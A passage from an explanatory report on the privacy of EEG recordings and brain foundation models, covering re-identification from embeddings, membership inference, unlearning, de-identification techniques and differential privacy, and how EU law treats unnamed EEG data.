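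Sleep stage was the most practical attribute in the audit. Given LaBraM's embeddings of people it had not trained on, a simple program identified the correct one of five sleep stages 70 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common stage would have been right 50 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.20 for guessing. This is unsurprising, since developers build such models partly to identify sleep stages. But a company that sends Maria's embeddings to a partner is also sending information about how she slept, even if the contract doesn't mention sleep.

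Keeping the model secret may not prevent this. Tai trained a program on one model's embeddings and then applied it to another's, using a linear formula to convert between the two. The program could still partly recover the spectra of new people in all six pairings, with average scores of 0.24 to 0.44. An attacker would still need access to the second model's output, because working out the conversion requires both models' embeddings of the same recordings.

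### Recognizing a person from an embedding

Tai could link embeddings to people only by using reference embeddings from those same people. A company that stores embeddings in its customers' accounts has such references.

The highest identity scores are also less impressive than they look, because the reference and the unnamed embeddings in the movement data came from the same recording run, so the electrodes had not moved between them. When Tai separated the two in time, accuracy in one BIOT experiment fell from 92 to 82 percent. Neither figure measures how well the method would work on another day.

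A July 2026 experiment, *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026), did test identification on a different day, using 62-channel EEG from 15 participants who each attended three sessions. Bindra trained a small emotion-recognition model and a separate identification program on the first two sessions, then tried to identify people in the third from the emotion model's embeddings.

The identification program was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. When Bindra shuffled the names in the data, accuracy dropped to chance, so the result did not come from how the test divided the recordings. Three other kinds of program scored between 35 and 43 percent.

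This is good evidence that a model can retain information that identifies people across sessions, even if its developers only wanted it to recognize emotions. It is weaker evidence about headbands, because the model was much smaller than a foundation model, the equipment had 62 electrodes, and the study included only 15 people, far fewer than a search would involve.

Identity is hard to remove from embeddings because they can encode it in many forms. Bindra deleted the 12 directions in the embeddings that best separated people. Accuracy fell from 48 to about 30 percent for the strongest identification program, but only from 37 to 34 percent for another. *The Identity Trap* used a more thorough method that reduced the accuracy of every linear identification program to chance, but a nonlinear one could still recover some identity information, especially from REVE. A company that tests its embeddings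 with only one kind of program could therefore mistakenly conclude that they are anonymous.

### Can an outsider tell who was in the training data?

In February 2026 Hanley and colleagues wrote that membership inference "has not been empirically demonstrated in brain foundation models", though they noted that researchers had demonstrated it on models for brain scans and on ordinary EEG classifiers. They asked whether a headband maker that trained a model on a public epilepsy archive together with its own customers' data could discover that one of those customers had been in the epilepsy study.

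The company wouldn't need the model for that, because it has both sets of recordings and could compare them directly, as described earlier. Membership inference matters more for an outsider who has the published model and an EEG of Maria but no access to the archive.

Tai's audit came out four months later and included a membership test, but it doesn't answer Hanley and colleagues' question. Tai left the pretrained models unchanged, trained small classifiers on their embeddings, and tried to identify which examples had been used to train a classifier. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.70.

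Those scores cover a few people whose data trained the add-on classifier. They don't measure exposure for the thousands whose recordings were used to pretrain BIOT, LaBraM or EEGPT. Measuring that would require retraining the large models with and without certain recordings, which Tai left for later work. Based on the published evidence, Hanley and colleagues' statement still holds for pretraining data.

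The closest evidence comes from heart recordings (ECGs). Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, pretrained models on five public ECG collections. Some of the models learned by filling in hidden stretches of a recording, as brain foundation models do. The attack on these models used how well they filled the gaps in a person's ECG. If a model does this unusually well, it may have been trained on that person's data.

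The results depended heavily on the collection. For one gap-filling model, the attack had an AUROC of 0.94 on a small group of people recorded in similar ways. It detected 67 percent of members at a threshold meant to wrongly flag only 1 percent of non-members. On the collection with the most data, the same attack did no better than guessing and detected nobody. A more elaborate attack that combined several statistics for each person had an AUROC of 0.67 on that collection and detected 22 percent of members.

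Even the higher scores may overstate how well the attack recognizes individuals. Wang and colleagues took their non-members (recordings not used to train the model) from other collections made with different equipment, so an attack could succeed by recognizing the equipment instead of the person. They acknowledge this, and argue that revealing which institution supplied the data is itself a privacy risk.

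A positive result, like one from a disease test, is more reliable when the attacker already has reason to suspect the person. If an attack detects 22 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of others, 96 percent of the people it flags are members when half of those tested were in the training data, but only 18 percent are when one in a hundred were. An insurer could therefore learn more by checking a few people it already suspected of having epilepsy than by checking all its customers.

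A headband maker's archive is large, which should make it harder to detect whether any one person's recordings were in the training data. But customers contribute very unequal amounts. Someone who recorded 500 nights has far more influence on the model than someone who meditated once, and might be easier to detect. Nobody seems to have tested this on EEG.

The harm also depends on what a person's presence in the training data reveals. Finding out that a headband maker trained its model on Maria's recordings would mainly reveal that she had used the headband, while finding out that her recordings came from a hospital's epilepsy archive would reveal something about her health. The risk is therefore probably greater for patients whose old hospital recordings a company adds to its training data than for the company's own customers.

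### Could a model give back a recording?

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites work in which researchers got language models and image generators to reproduce some of their training data by prompting them repeatedly. Hanley and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that brain foundation models also memorize training data, but say it is unknown whether they do and how anyone would extract it. They suggest that an attacker might supply a fragment of someone's EEG and let the model complete it.

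That attack is limited because it requires a distinctive fragment of Maria's recording, so the attacker must already have some of her EEG. The completion would also tend to be too smooth. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of all plausible signals, so it leaves out random detail unless it has memorized that stretch of the recording.

A model probably can't store a whole archive exactly. With four channels sampled 256 times a second, 50,000 hours of EEG contain about 184 billion voltages. A model with ten million parameters would have one parameter for every 18,000 voltages. It could still memorize a few stretches of recording, particularly unusual ones or ones that appeared many times in training.

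Tai's audit did not cover waveform reconstruction, so it is not evidence that reconstruction is impossible. Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers check for memorization and membership inference before releasing a model. If the risks remain unclear, they favor giving outsiders controlled access instead of publishing the parameters. An outsider who can only submit EEG and receive a sleep stage has much less information to exploit than one who has the complete model.

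### Why deleting a recording leaves the model unchanged

Suppose Maria deletes her account and the company erases all her recordings. The company can no longer leak those files or train models on them. But its existing model doesn't change, because it doesn't read the recordings when it runs.

Training changes the parameters in many small steps. When the software reaches a stretch of Maria's EEG, it makes an adjustment of the form

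new parameters = old parameters − η × g,

where g is the direction in which the error on that stretch grows fastest, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. The next step, on someone else's EEG, starts from the parameters that Maria's data has already changed, so its own adjustment is slightly different too. After a million steps, her influence is mixed into everyone else's. The company can't simply subtract her adjustments, even if it kept a record of them.

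For this reason, the *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) distinguishes between erasing stored data and making an AI model forget it. Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich (2026) point out in *Memory Undone* that traces of data may also persist in whatever people built from it. If the company fine-tuned its model into a sleep tracker and a meditation coach, both products carry some influence from Maria's recordings. If the company published the model, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

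### Retraining and unlearning

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without Maria's recordings. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes this as the most straightforward approach, but impractical in many real uses because of the computing and time it requires. This is less of a problem for a company that trains a new version every year anyway. With little extra computing, it could leave out the recordings of everyone who had asked for deletion since the last version and then withdraw the old model, though Maria might have to wait a year.

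Developers can reduce the retraining needed to delete a person's data if they plan for deletion in advance. *Machine unlearning via GAN* (2021) describes a method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models. If all of Maria's recordings are in one of ten parts, the company has to retrain only that model, which takes about a tenth of the work. The benefit shrinks when many people ask for deletion. Ten requests spread at random over ten parts would affect 6.5 parts on average. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which is a serious drawback for foundation models because they generally improve with more data.

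Both remedies require the company to find Maria's recordings, which some privacy measures make harder. If the company has given each night's recording a new code, or destroyed the link between her code and her name, it may no longer know which recordings to leave out. EMOTIV's customers, for instance, would probably have to ask for removal from a model before deleting their accounts.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by changing the finished model's parameters directly. For example, a developer might run training in reverse on Maria's recordings until the model predicts them no better than those of someone outside the training data. *MUBox* (2025) defines the goal as a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without her data that still works well for everyone else. These two aims can conflict because the parameters that help predict Maria's alpha waves also help predict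 other people's.

Approximate unlearning is hard to verify. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) applied it to a model that judges how engaged people are, removing every clip of selected people rather than individual clips. The standard for comparison was a model retrained from scratch without those people. That makes sense in research, but a company that had already retrained its model would not need the approximation.

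Maria would find it even harder to check. She could run a membership test on the model before and after, but if the test couldn't detect her before, a negative result afterward wouldn't be evidence that anything had changed. She would have to trust the company or an outside auditor with access to the company's training records.

Even perfect unlearning would do little to limit what the model can infer about Maria. In Tai's audit, the programs recovered sleep stages and spectral features from people they had never trained on, because what they had learned from other people still applied. If Maria's recordings were removed from the training data of half a million customers, the model could still process a new night of her EEG almost exactly as well. To prevent that, she would have to keep new recordings away from the model, or the company would have to change them before using them.

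## Can recordings be altered to hide who they came from?

Researchers can alter an EEG recording so that a particular program no longer recognizes the person, sometimes with little loss of usefulness. But none of the methods tested so far hides people from every kind of program while keeping the recordings useful. Some of the most impressive results come from tests against a program trained only on unaltered recordings, but a real attacker could also train a program on altered ones.

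### Why identity is hard to remove

A company can delete Maria Lund's name without changing the rest of her data, but the information that identifies her in her EEG isn't stored in a separate field. The frequency of her sleep spindles helps to identify her, and a sleep-staging program needs those same spindles to find intermediate sleep. If the company filtered them out, it would remove the identifying frequency along with the signal the program needs.

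Recordings also differ much more between people than between the tasks they are meant to distinguish. Muhaimin and Nagarajan measured how much signal strength varied in recordings made to tell imagined movements apart. On their scale, the difference was 3.24 between people and 0.25 between movements. By that measure, a method could remove 90 percent of the difference between people, and what remained would still be larger than the original difference between movements.

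Engineers already even out differences between people so that one program works for everyone, and this provides some protection without making the recordings less useful. A standard method, Euclidean alignment, rescales each person's recordings so that everyone's average covariance is the same. In Muhaimin and Nagarajan's tests, this lowered the success rate of the best covariance-based attack from 90.8 to 69.0 percent among nine people and to 48.4 percent among 54. It also made the decoding of imagined movements slightly more accurate. Further protection generally makes the recordings less useful.

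### Noise and missing features

Gomasta and colleagues summarized each window of EEG as 17 numbers and tested two simple defenses, checking whether the altered numbers could still be used to tell rest from mental arithmetic. The first defense added random noise to each number, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that number's own. Balanced accuracy for identity fell from 0.718 to 0.594, while accuracy on the task hardly changed (from 0.608 to 0.602, where guessing gives 0.5). The second defense instead blanked out the eight numbers that revealed most about identity, sex and age. Balanced accuracy for identity fell to 0.518, and accuracy on the task did not fall.

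Both results are still around 20 times better than guessing among 36 people. Blanking out features also works poorly against several inferences at once, because each inference relies on different features. For example, theta strength was most closely tied to sex, and beta strength to identity.

Random noise also protects long recordings less than short ones, because an attacker can average it away if the company adds fresh noise to every window. Averaging the 960 half-minute windows of one night would shrink the noise about 31-fold but leave Maria's lasting features, so the company would need far more noise to protect a night than a single window.

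### Adding a false signature

Learned perturbation replaces random noise with a pattern designed by a neural network. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, first train a network with two outputs, one for the useful task and one for the person. They then search for a faint pattern δ to add to a recording x, by minimizing

(change in the task output) + β × (error in identifying the person from x + δ),

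where β sets the balance between the two. The pattern thus makes identification easier for this network, which sounds backwards. The purpose is to mislead the next one. A recognizer that trains on the altered recordings learns the conspicuous added pattern and neglects the person's real brain features.

Average identification accuracy across seven datasets and three types of neural network fell from 70.0 percent to about 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. Accuracy on the useful tasks fell by only two to three points. Meng and colleagues also tested a recognizer with a different design, a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Its accuracy fell from 55.3 to 25.6 percent with one pattern per person, but only to 48.3 percent with a separate pattern for every trial.

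*User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports a more serious problem. When the researchers trained recognizers on altered recordings but tested them on unaltered ones, the earlier method gave good protection in only one of nine combinations of dataset and network.

Chen and colleagues proposed four replacements, each of which adds one fixed pattern to all of a person's recordings. One pattern is random, one is a square wave, and a neural network optimizes the other two. Identification of people in unaltered recordings fell from 76 percent to between 9 and 13 percent, close to the 7 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the useful tasks fell by less than two points. Shifting the recordings in time, or cutting them up and shuffling the pieces, greatly weakened the protection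 from the random pattern. These changes weakened the other three less, although one recognizer still reached 31 percent accuracy among nine people after time shifts.

These patterns suit a research group that publishes a dataset and wants to stop others from using it to recognize people elsewhere, but they suit a headband maker's archive much less. If all of Maria's nights carry the same pattern, it links them to one another, and Meng and colleagues note that someone could identify users by it. An attacker could also extract the pattern and subtract it. In several of Chen and colleagues' datasets, the pattern was about 0.3 times as strong as the EEG. Averaging 100 trials would shrink unrelated brain activity to a tenth of its strength and leave the pattern unchanged, so the pattern would stand out clearly.

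### The 2025 sleep experiment

Fuhrmeister and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a headband maker's situation. They used the two-channel home recordings mentioned earlier, from 35 people aged 25 to 60. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that takes in a signal and puts out an altered version of it. Two other networks judged each altered signal. One identified the sleep stage and the other identified the sleeper. The autoencoder's training minimized

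w₁ × (sleep-stage error) − w₂ × (identification error) + w₃ × (distance from the original signal).

The minus sign rewards the autoencoder when the recognizer fails. The third term keeps the output looking like EEG. The researchers kept both evaluation models fixed during this training so that the recognizer couldn't get worse.

The result was excellent by the usual standard. The recognizer's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.030, about the same as guessing (0.029), while the accuracy of sleep staging fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. REM sleep became noticeably harder to detect, but intermediate sleep became easier.

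Fuhrmeister and colleagues then trained a new recognizer from scratch on the altered recordings, a step they say earlier work on a similar autoencoder had omitted. The new recognizer identified the right person 65 percent of the time.

| Recognizer | Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered | 0.86 |
| Original | Altered | 0.030 |
| Newly trained | Altered | 0.65 |
| Guessing | | 0.029 |

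The autoencoder had therefore stopped one recognizer from identifying people without removing most of the identifying information from the signal. During training, it only had to find changes that caused errors in that fixed recognizer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different sleep-staging network, the old recognizer scored 0.01 and a new one scored 0.62.

A real attacker could usually train a new recognizer on the altered recordings. If the company keeps Maria's nights under one code, anyone with the files can train a recognizer on some of her altered nights and link others to them. If the company publishes its autoencoder or an outsider steals it, the outsider can also run a named reference recording through it and compare the result with the altered nights. Testing the alteration only against an outdated recognizer therefore provides very little evidence of safety.

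The 65 percent figure may be too high for recordings made on another night. The researchers seem to have divided the data so that pieces of the same night could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes recognition easier. That would affect the 86 percent figure too, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either number.

Averages also hide differences in risk between people. Some sleepers remained far more recognizable than others after the alteration, but these were mostly different people when the researchers used a different sleep-staging network. Fuhrmeister and colleagues suggest finding such people before releasing the data and leaving out their recordings.

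### An encoder trained against adapting attackers

*NeuroPriv* addresses part of this problem by training its encoder alongside networks that learn to infer private traits. Gomasta and colleagues expand the 17 summary numbers to 153 by adding the product of every pair, and the encoder condenses these into a short embedding. Four small networks take the embedding as input: one performs the useful task, and the other three are trained to infer sex, age group and identity. As these three improve, the training adjusts the encoder to make them fail again.

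The researchers then discarded the three opponents and trained new programs on the embeddings. Identity accuracy was 0.206, down from 0.692 without the encoder. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.563 for sex and from 0.789 to 0.467 for age group, while performance on the useful task fell only from 0.788 to 0.781. The encoder balanced privacy and usefulness much better than adding noise or blanking out features, and its protection held against new attack programs of three standard kinds.

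An identity score of 0.206 is still about seven times the chance level of 0.028, and it comes from a single window. Combining windows could identify people more reliably. If 21 of every 100 windows were matched to the right person and the rest were spread evenly over the other 35 people, each of those people would get about two matches, so choosing the most frequent match over 100 windows would nearly always identify the right person. Pooling would help less in practice because real errors tend to fall on a few similar people. Gomasta and colleagues report no test of pooling, and they caution that they used one laboratory dataset and did not test recognition across sessions.

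The encoder's output is no longer EEG. It suits an app that needs one answer, such as whether someone is concentrating, but a company couldn't use it later to study sleep. This limits both the risk and the value of the data, and makes it unsuitable for the developer of a general-purpose brain foundation model, who needs data with many uses.

Another limit is that someone must choose in advance which traits to hide. *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) extends learned perturbation to identity, gender and experience with brain-computer interfaces, and accuracy for gender and experience fell close to guessing. The researchers had labels for all three, but a company can't train an encoder to hide signs of early dementia if it doesn't know which customers have them. In sleep recordings, hiding even age would probably make the data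 less useful for identifying sleep stages, because the best clues to age are the spindles and slow waves that define those stages.

### The Notre Dame alignment method

Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method, which uses no neural network, treats each trial's covariance as a point, as the nearest-average attack described earlier does. Each person's trials form a cluster, and the clusters differ in where their centers lie and how their points spread around the center. The method removes both differences.

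The first step moves every person's center to the average center of the whole group. With a single channel, this would mean scaling Maria's signal up or down until its average strength matched everyone else's. With several channels, this step also remixes the channels. The second step stretches and rotates each cluster until its spread matches the group's. Two optional steps make small corrections. The program then rebuilds each trial as an ordinary EEG signal with the new covariance.

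Neither main step is enough by itself. With only the centers moved, the best attack still identified 29.5 percent of trials among nine people and 59.0 percent among 54. With only the spread matched, it identified about 84 percent in both groups. The full method cut the accuracy of the best of five covariance attacks from 90.8 percent to 15.6 percent among nine people, and to 9.9 percent among 54. The researchers trained these attacks from scratch on altered recordings and tested them on another session, which avoids the flaw that the sleep experiment exposed. Pooling a person's trials no longer helped, and no pooling rule beat chance by more than two percentage points.

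The method lowered decoding accuracy by 7.0 points in the smaller group and 2.1 in the larger. Each loss was about a seventh of the programs' margin over guessing, which differed between the groups because the first task had four possible answers and the second had two. Stronger settings lowered decoding accuracy further. Doubling the strength of the second step in the smaller group lowered it from 64.9 to 55.2 percent, but lowered the best attack's success rate only from 15.6 to 12.8 percent.

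Muhaimin and Nagarajan warn that the method doesn't provide "universal EEG anonymization", because it protects only against programs that use covariance. They tested two other programs.

| What the attack uses | 9 people, before | 9 people, after | 54 people, before | 54 people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, best of five | 90.8% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 9.9% |
| Power in each channel | 84.3% | 72.7% | 69.0% | 33.6% |
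| Signal over time, deep network | 94.4% | 83.3% | 79.1% | 38.1% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

This is probably partly because the method mainly remixes the channels at each instant. Remixing can't move a peak in the spectrum, so an alpha peak at 9.5 cycles a second stays at 9.5.

Learned perturbation has the opposite gap, weakening a deep network but not the best covariance attack. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan reproduced Meng and colleagues' method on the nine people, the network's accuracy fell from 68.7 to 8.5 percent, while the covariance attack stayed at 90.8 percent. Applying both defenses to the same recordings might close both gaps, but nobody yet knows whether it would. Neither group's main result revealed the weakness in its own defense, because each group had chosen attackers that use the features its defense alters.

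The method would also need changes before a sleep headband could use it, because it keeps only frequencies from 8 to 30 cycles a second, which removes the slow waves of deep sleep. The researchers assume that the attacker never obtains the transform calculated for each person, and they leave attackers who know more to later work.

### What differential privacy promises

The evidence for all the defenses so far comes from tests against particular attackers, and a better attacker might defeat them. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds for any attacker, whatever program or outside information they have.

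Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomized procedure M releases something computed from the dataset, such as an average with noise added. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Replacing Maria's data with someone else's can make any result at most e^ε (epsilon) times as likely, apart from a very small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the output doesn't depend on her data. Smaller values protect her better but require more noise.

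Suppose an observer initially thinks a dataset is equally likely to contain Maria's data or a substitute's. For each value of ε, the table shows the most certain they could become after seeing the release, ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | 50% could become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

A company's claim that it uses differential privacy tells customers almost nothing about how well they are protected unless the company gives ε. The company must also say what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single night at ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a customer with 300 nights a much weaker guarantee of ε = 30.

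### Differential privacy on hospital recordings

In September 2026, Sadiq and Toorani published a test of this approach on 122 clinical recordings from 17 patients. They reduced each patient's EEG to a row of 363 numbers, 11 for each of 33 channels. They then shrank any row whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) was over 2, so that two patients' rows could differ by at most 4. Finally, they added random noise proportional to that limit and released the whole noisy table.

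At ε = 10, already a very weak privacy guarantee, the noise added to each number had a standard deviation of 2.0. A row of length 2 with 363 entries has a typical entry of only about 0.1, so the noise was about 19 times as large as the signal. The correlation between original and noisy values was 0.05, and it rose only to 0.07 at ε = 20.

Sadiq and Toorani also trained a program to tell the five patients with epileptic seizures from the other 12. With the original numbers, its balanced accuracy was a modest 0.675. With the noisy numbers, it classed all 17 patients as epileptic. A second kind of noise, drawn from the Laplace distribution, left more of the data intact, but balanced accuracy was 0.342, worse than guessing. With so few patients and only one random draw of noise per setting, the exact scores mean little, but the noise clearly made the data less useful overall.

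Sadiq and Toorani acknowledge that the formal guarantee also has gaps. The Laplace noise was about 19 times too small for the guarantee to hold. The Gaussian noise was large enough, but the researchers first rescaled the numbers using medians calculated from the same patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

The study did not test any attacks on the noisy table, so it is unknown how well the table hides the patients in practice. Data too noisy for diagnosis may still be identifiable. If someone has the exact original rows of two patients, they can guess which patient produced a noisy row by choosing the closer original. When the originals are 4 apart and the noise is 2.0, this guess is right 84 percent of the time. Someone with only a recording from another day would do worse.

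Muhaimin and Nagarajan added calibrated noise to the covariance of each EEG trial, then attacked the protected data. Their privacy guarantee covered only single trials. Accuracy in decoding imagined movements fell to between 29 and 36 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best attack still identified people 22 to 34 percent of the time, two to three times the chance level.

Differential privacy works much better when nobody needs to release each person's row. One person can shift an average over 10,000 customers only a ten-thousandth as far as they can shift their own row, so noise 10,000 times smaller gives the same guarantee. Developers can also limit each person's influence on every step of training a model and add noise to each step. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, list experiments that did this for sleep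 staging and epilepsy, and warn that accuracy suffers when datasets are small and signals weak. A headband maker with half a million customers would therefore lose far less accuracy than a hospital with 17 patients. This kind of training protects the people whose recordings were used to train the model, but not people whose recordings the model processes later.

### Synthetic recordings and training on the phone

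A company could also train a generator on real EEG and share only the artificial recordings it produces, which don't belong to any real person. But a generator can copy its training data too closely, and one that avoids this may produce poor EEG. Chen and colleagues point out that programs trained on low-quality artificial recordings perform worse.

Synthetic data can also reveal who was in the training set. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes a membership inference attack on generators that produce tables of personal data. The attack needs only the synthetic table, yet it found measurable leakage from some of the best generators. The experiment didn't involve EEG, so it doesn't show how much synthetic EEG would leak, but it gives companies reason not to assume that synthetic recordings are anonymous.

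Another approach, federated learning, keeps Maria's recordings on her phone. The phone downloads the current model, trains it on her overnight recordings, and sends back only the changed parameters, which the company averages with those from many other phones. The company's servers then hold no archive of recordings for a thief to copy. However, the parameter changes still depend on her data, and in other fields researchers have partly reconstructed training data from such changes.

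Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Maria's phone might add a large random number to its update while another phone subtracts the same number, so each update is meaningless by itself but the total is correct. Sun and colleagues caution that someone who compares the totals from many rounds may still be able to isolate one person's contribution. The finished model has the same risks as one trained on a central archive, unless the developers add differential privacy.

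With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates a result from encrypted EEG without decrypting it. Sun and colleagues rank protection methods by how firmly they block access and place this one in the highest of four levels, though it is slow and requires simpler models. But encryption leaves the recording itself unchanged, so anyone who has the key can recognize Maria as easily as before.

### How removing names compares

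Removing names and email addresses doesn't make a recording less useful, and it stops a casual reader of the file from seeing whose recording it is, but it leaves the voltages unchanged. The "before" scores in these experiments come from signals without names, so they show how recognizable a recording remains after a procedure like Interaxon's. In the sleep experiment that score was 86 percent, and an autoencoder built to hide identity only lowered it to 65 percent.

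Altering the signal achieves little if the file still contains the headband's serial number and exact times. It also may not stop the company from finding the original in Maria's account. Chen and colleagues' altered trials had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 with the originals, so a search for the most similar stretch of signal would probably find the right one.

An outsider could check a company's claim of anonymity only if the company published the following:

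- Every field that stays in the files, including time stamps, device numbers, pulse and movement, and whether the company keeps the originals or a key.
- The method of alteration and its settings. For differential privacy, this means ε, δ, whether the guarantee covers a window, a night or a person, and the total over all releases.
- What the simulated attacker had, such as a named recording from another night or a copy of the altering program.
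- Identification scores from several kinds of recognizer, all newly trained on altered recordings, using at least covariance, the power spectrum and the signal over time. The tests should use different nights and pool all of a customer's recordings.
- The number of people tested, the chance level, and the results for the most recognizable customers as well as the average. If a recognizer found none of 100 people, its true success rate in a group of that size could still be about 3 percent.
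- How well programs can infer age, sex and health conditions before and after the alteration, and how much accuracy the product loses.
- Enough altered recordings, or supervised access to them, for independent researchers to try attacks that the company didn't think of.

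## Does the law treat EEG without names as anonymous?

In the European Union, a recording without a name or email address is still personal data for a company that can connect it to a customer's account. Canadian law very probably treats it the same way. In the United States, the answer depends on which law applies, and the main health privacy law usually doesn't cover headband makers. American tests of de-identification also give weight to a company's precautions and promises, so a company can more easily argue there that unnamed recordings fall outside the law.

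We can apply each law to the same case. An EEG headband maker copies Maria Lund's March 3 recording into a folder for training AI and removes her name and email address from the copy. It keeps her account, which contains her name and the original recording.

### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an "identified or identifiable" person. It also applies to companies outside the EU, such as Interaxon, when they sell to people there. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so it doesn't limit how long a company can keep that data or what the company can use it for.

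To decide whether Maria is identifiable, a company must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify her, whether by the company or by someone else. Cost, time and available technology all matter. A method doesn't count if its chance of success is insignificant in practice, for instance because the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort, so data can be anonymous even if some risk of identification remains.

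The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

Under the guidelines, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require knowing their names. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising firm that receives only codes derived from the settings of people's devices. The firm uses the codes to follow people across websites and choose their advertisements, so it has identified them. Similarly, a headband maker that uses code 58213 to decide what Maria's app offers her has identified her.

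The EDPB warns against arguing that data is anonymous because nobody has a motive to identify the people in it. Motives are hard to prove and can change. A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, since the parties can revise or ignore it. Depending on the circumstances, a company may also have to consider re-identification by rogue employees, partners and criminals. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

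The headband maker's own copy is still personal data, because the company has Maria's account and can easily find it by searching its accounts for the same voltages. The EDPB states that a company which makes data anonymous for a recipient, but not for itself, must keep treating it as personal data. The headband maker therefore needs a legal basis for training on the recordings and must tell customers about the training. If the recordings count as health data, as sleep EEG well might, it also needs one of a few special justifications, such as explicit consent.

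Under the guidelines, companies should not call the recordings "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable. Even anonymizing personal data needs a legal basis.

### When another organization receives the recordings

Suppose the headband maker sends a university the coded recordings but not the customers' account records. The leading case on this kind of arrangement involves the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 the SRB arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments, labeled each comment with a random 33-digit code, and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names.

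Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told people. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data because Deloitte could not find out who wrote them.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other data. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way, and courts interpret the two together.

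The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people. As the EDPB explains, that duty arises when an organization collects the data, so only the collector's point of view matters. A headband maker must therefore tell Maria who will receive her recordings, even if the recipient could never identify her.

The ruling also limits what a recipient can do with data that is anonymous to it. If the university passes the recordings to a clinic that might be able to match them to its own named EEGs, they are personal data for that transfer and for whatever the clinic does with them. A contractor that follows the headband maker's instructions in training the model can't treat the recordings as anonymous either. Under the guidelines, it has to assess the data from the headband maker's point of view, and the headband maker can identify Maria.

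Whether the recordings are anonymous for an independent university depends on the facts, and lawyers can reasonably disagree. The 2026 expert consensus that re-identification from EEG alone is unlikely supports the university's case that they are. That case would be weaker if the files included exact bedtimes or a headband's serial number, or if the university's own hospital held a collection of named EEGs.

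Lawyers also disagree about whether the law should work this way. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The EDPB had argued against this approach in court, warning that recipients could then share or publish coded data without restriction. digidata (2026), in *Context Is Not a Loophole*, disagrees with the EDPB's position and calls much of the criticism from civil society groups "legally poor". It argues that companies will keep using personal data under messier and more opaque arrangements if the law gives them no benefit for anonymizing data for a particular recipient.

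### Three criteria for anonymous data

The guidelines also offer a technical test with three criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous.

| Criterion | The data passes if | Unnamed headband recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no unique combination of values belongs to a single person | fail, since no two people's recordings are the same |
| No Linkage | nobody can connect a record to data about the same person elsewhere | fail for the company, which has the originals |
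| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from it | fail if someone can tell whose recording it is |

Pernet and colleagues point out that the EDPB distinguishes isolating a record from singling out a person. A record is isolated if it is unique in its dataset. Under the EDPB's guidelines, singling out also requires that someone can associate the record with a particular individual, using information and means they are reasonably likely to have. This definition is narrower than the technical one used in EEG research. Experiments that recognize people by their EEG are therefore good evidence that recordings fail the first criterion, but they don't prove that the recordings are personal data for everyone who holds them.

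The EDPB suggests that records of patients' physiological states may meet the linkage criterion if many patients have similar values and the state is likely to vary over time. A single pulse reading might qualify. EEG fits these conditions poorly because a person's spindle frequency and alpha peak stay much the same for months or years.

The third criterion addresses a difficulty in all health research, which is that any useful dataset lets people draw conclusions about somebody. In the guidelines' example, a bank finds a pattern in old loan records and uses it to predict that a new applicant won't repay. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't turn the old records into personal data, because the applicant was never in them.

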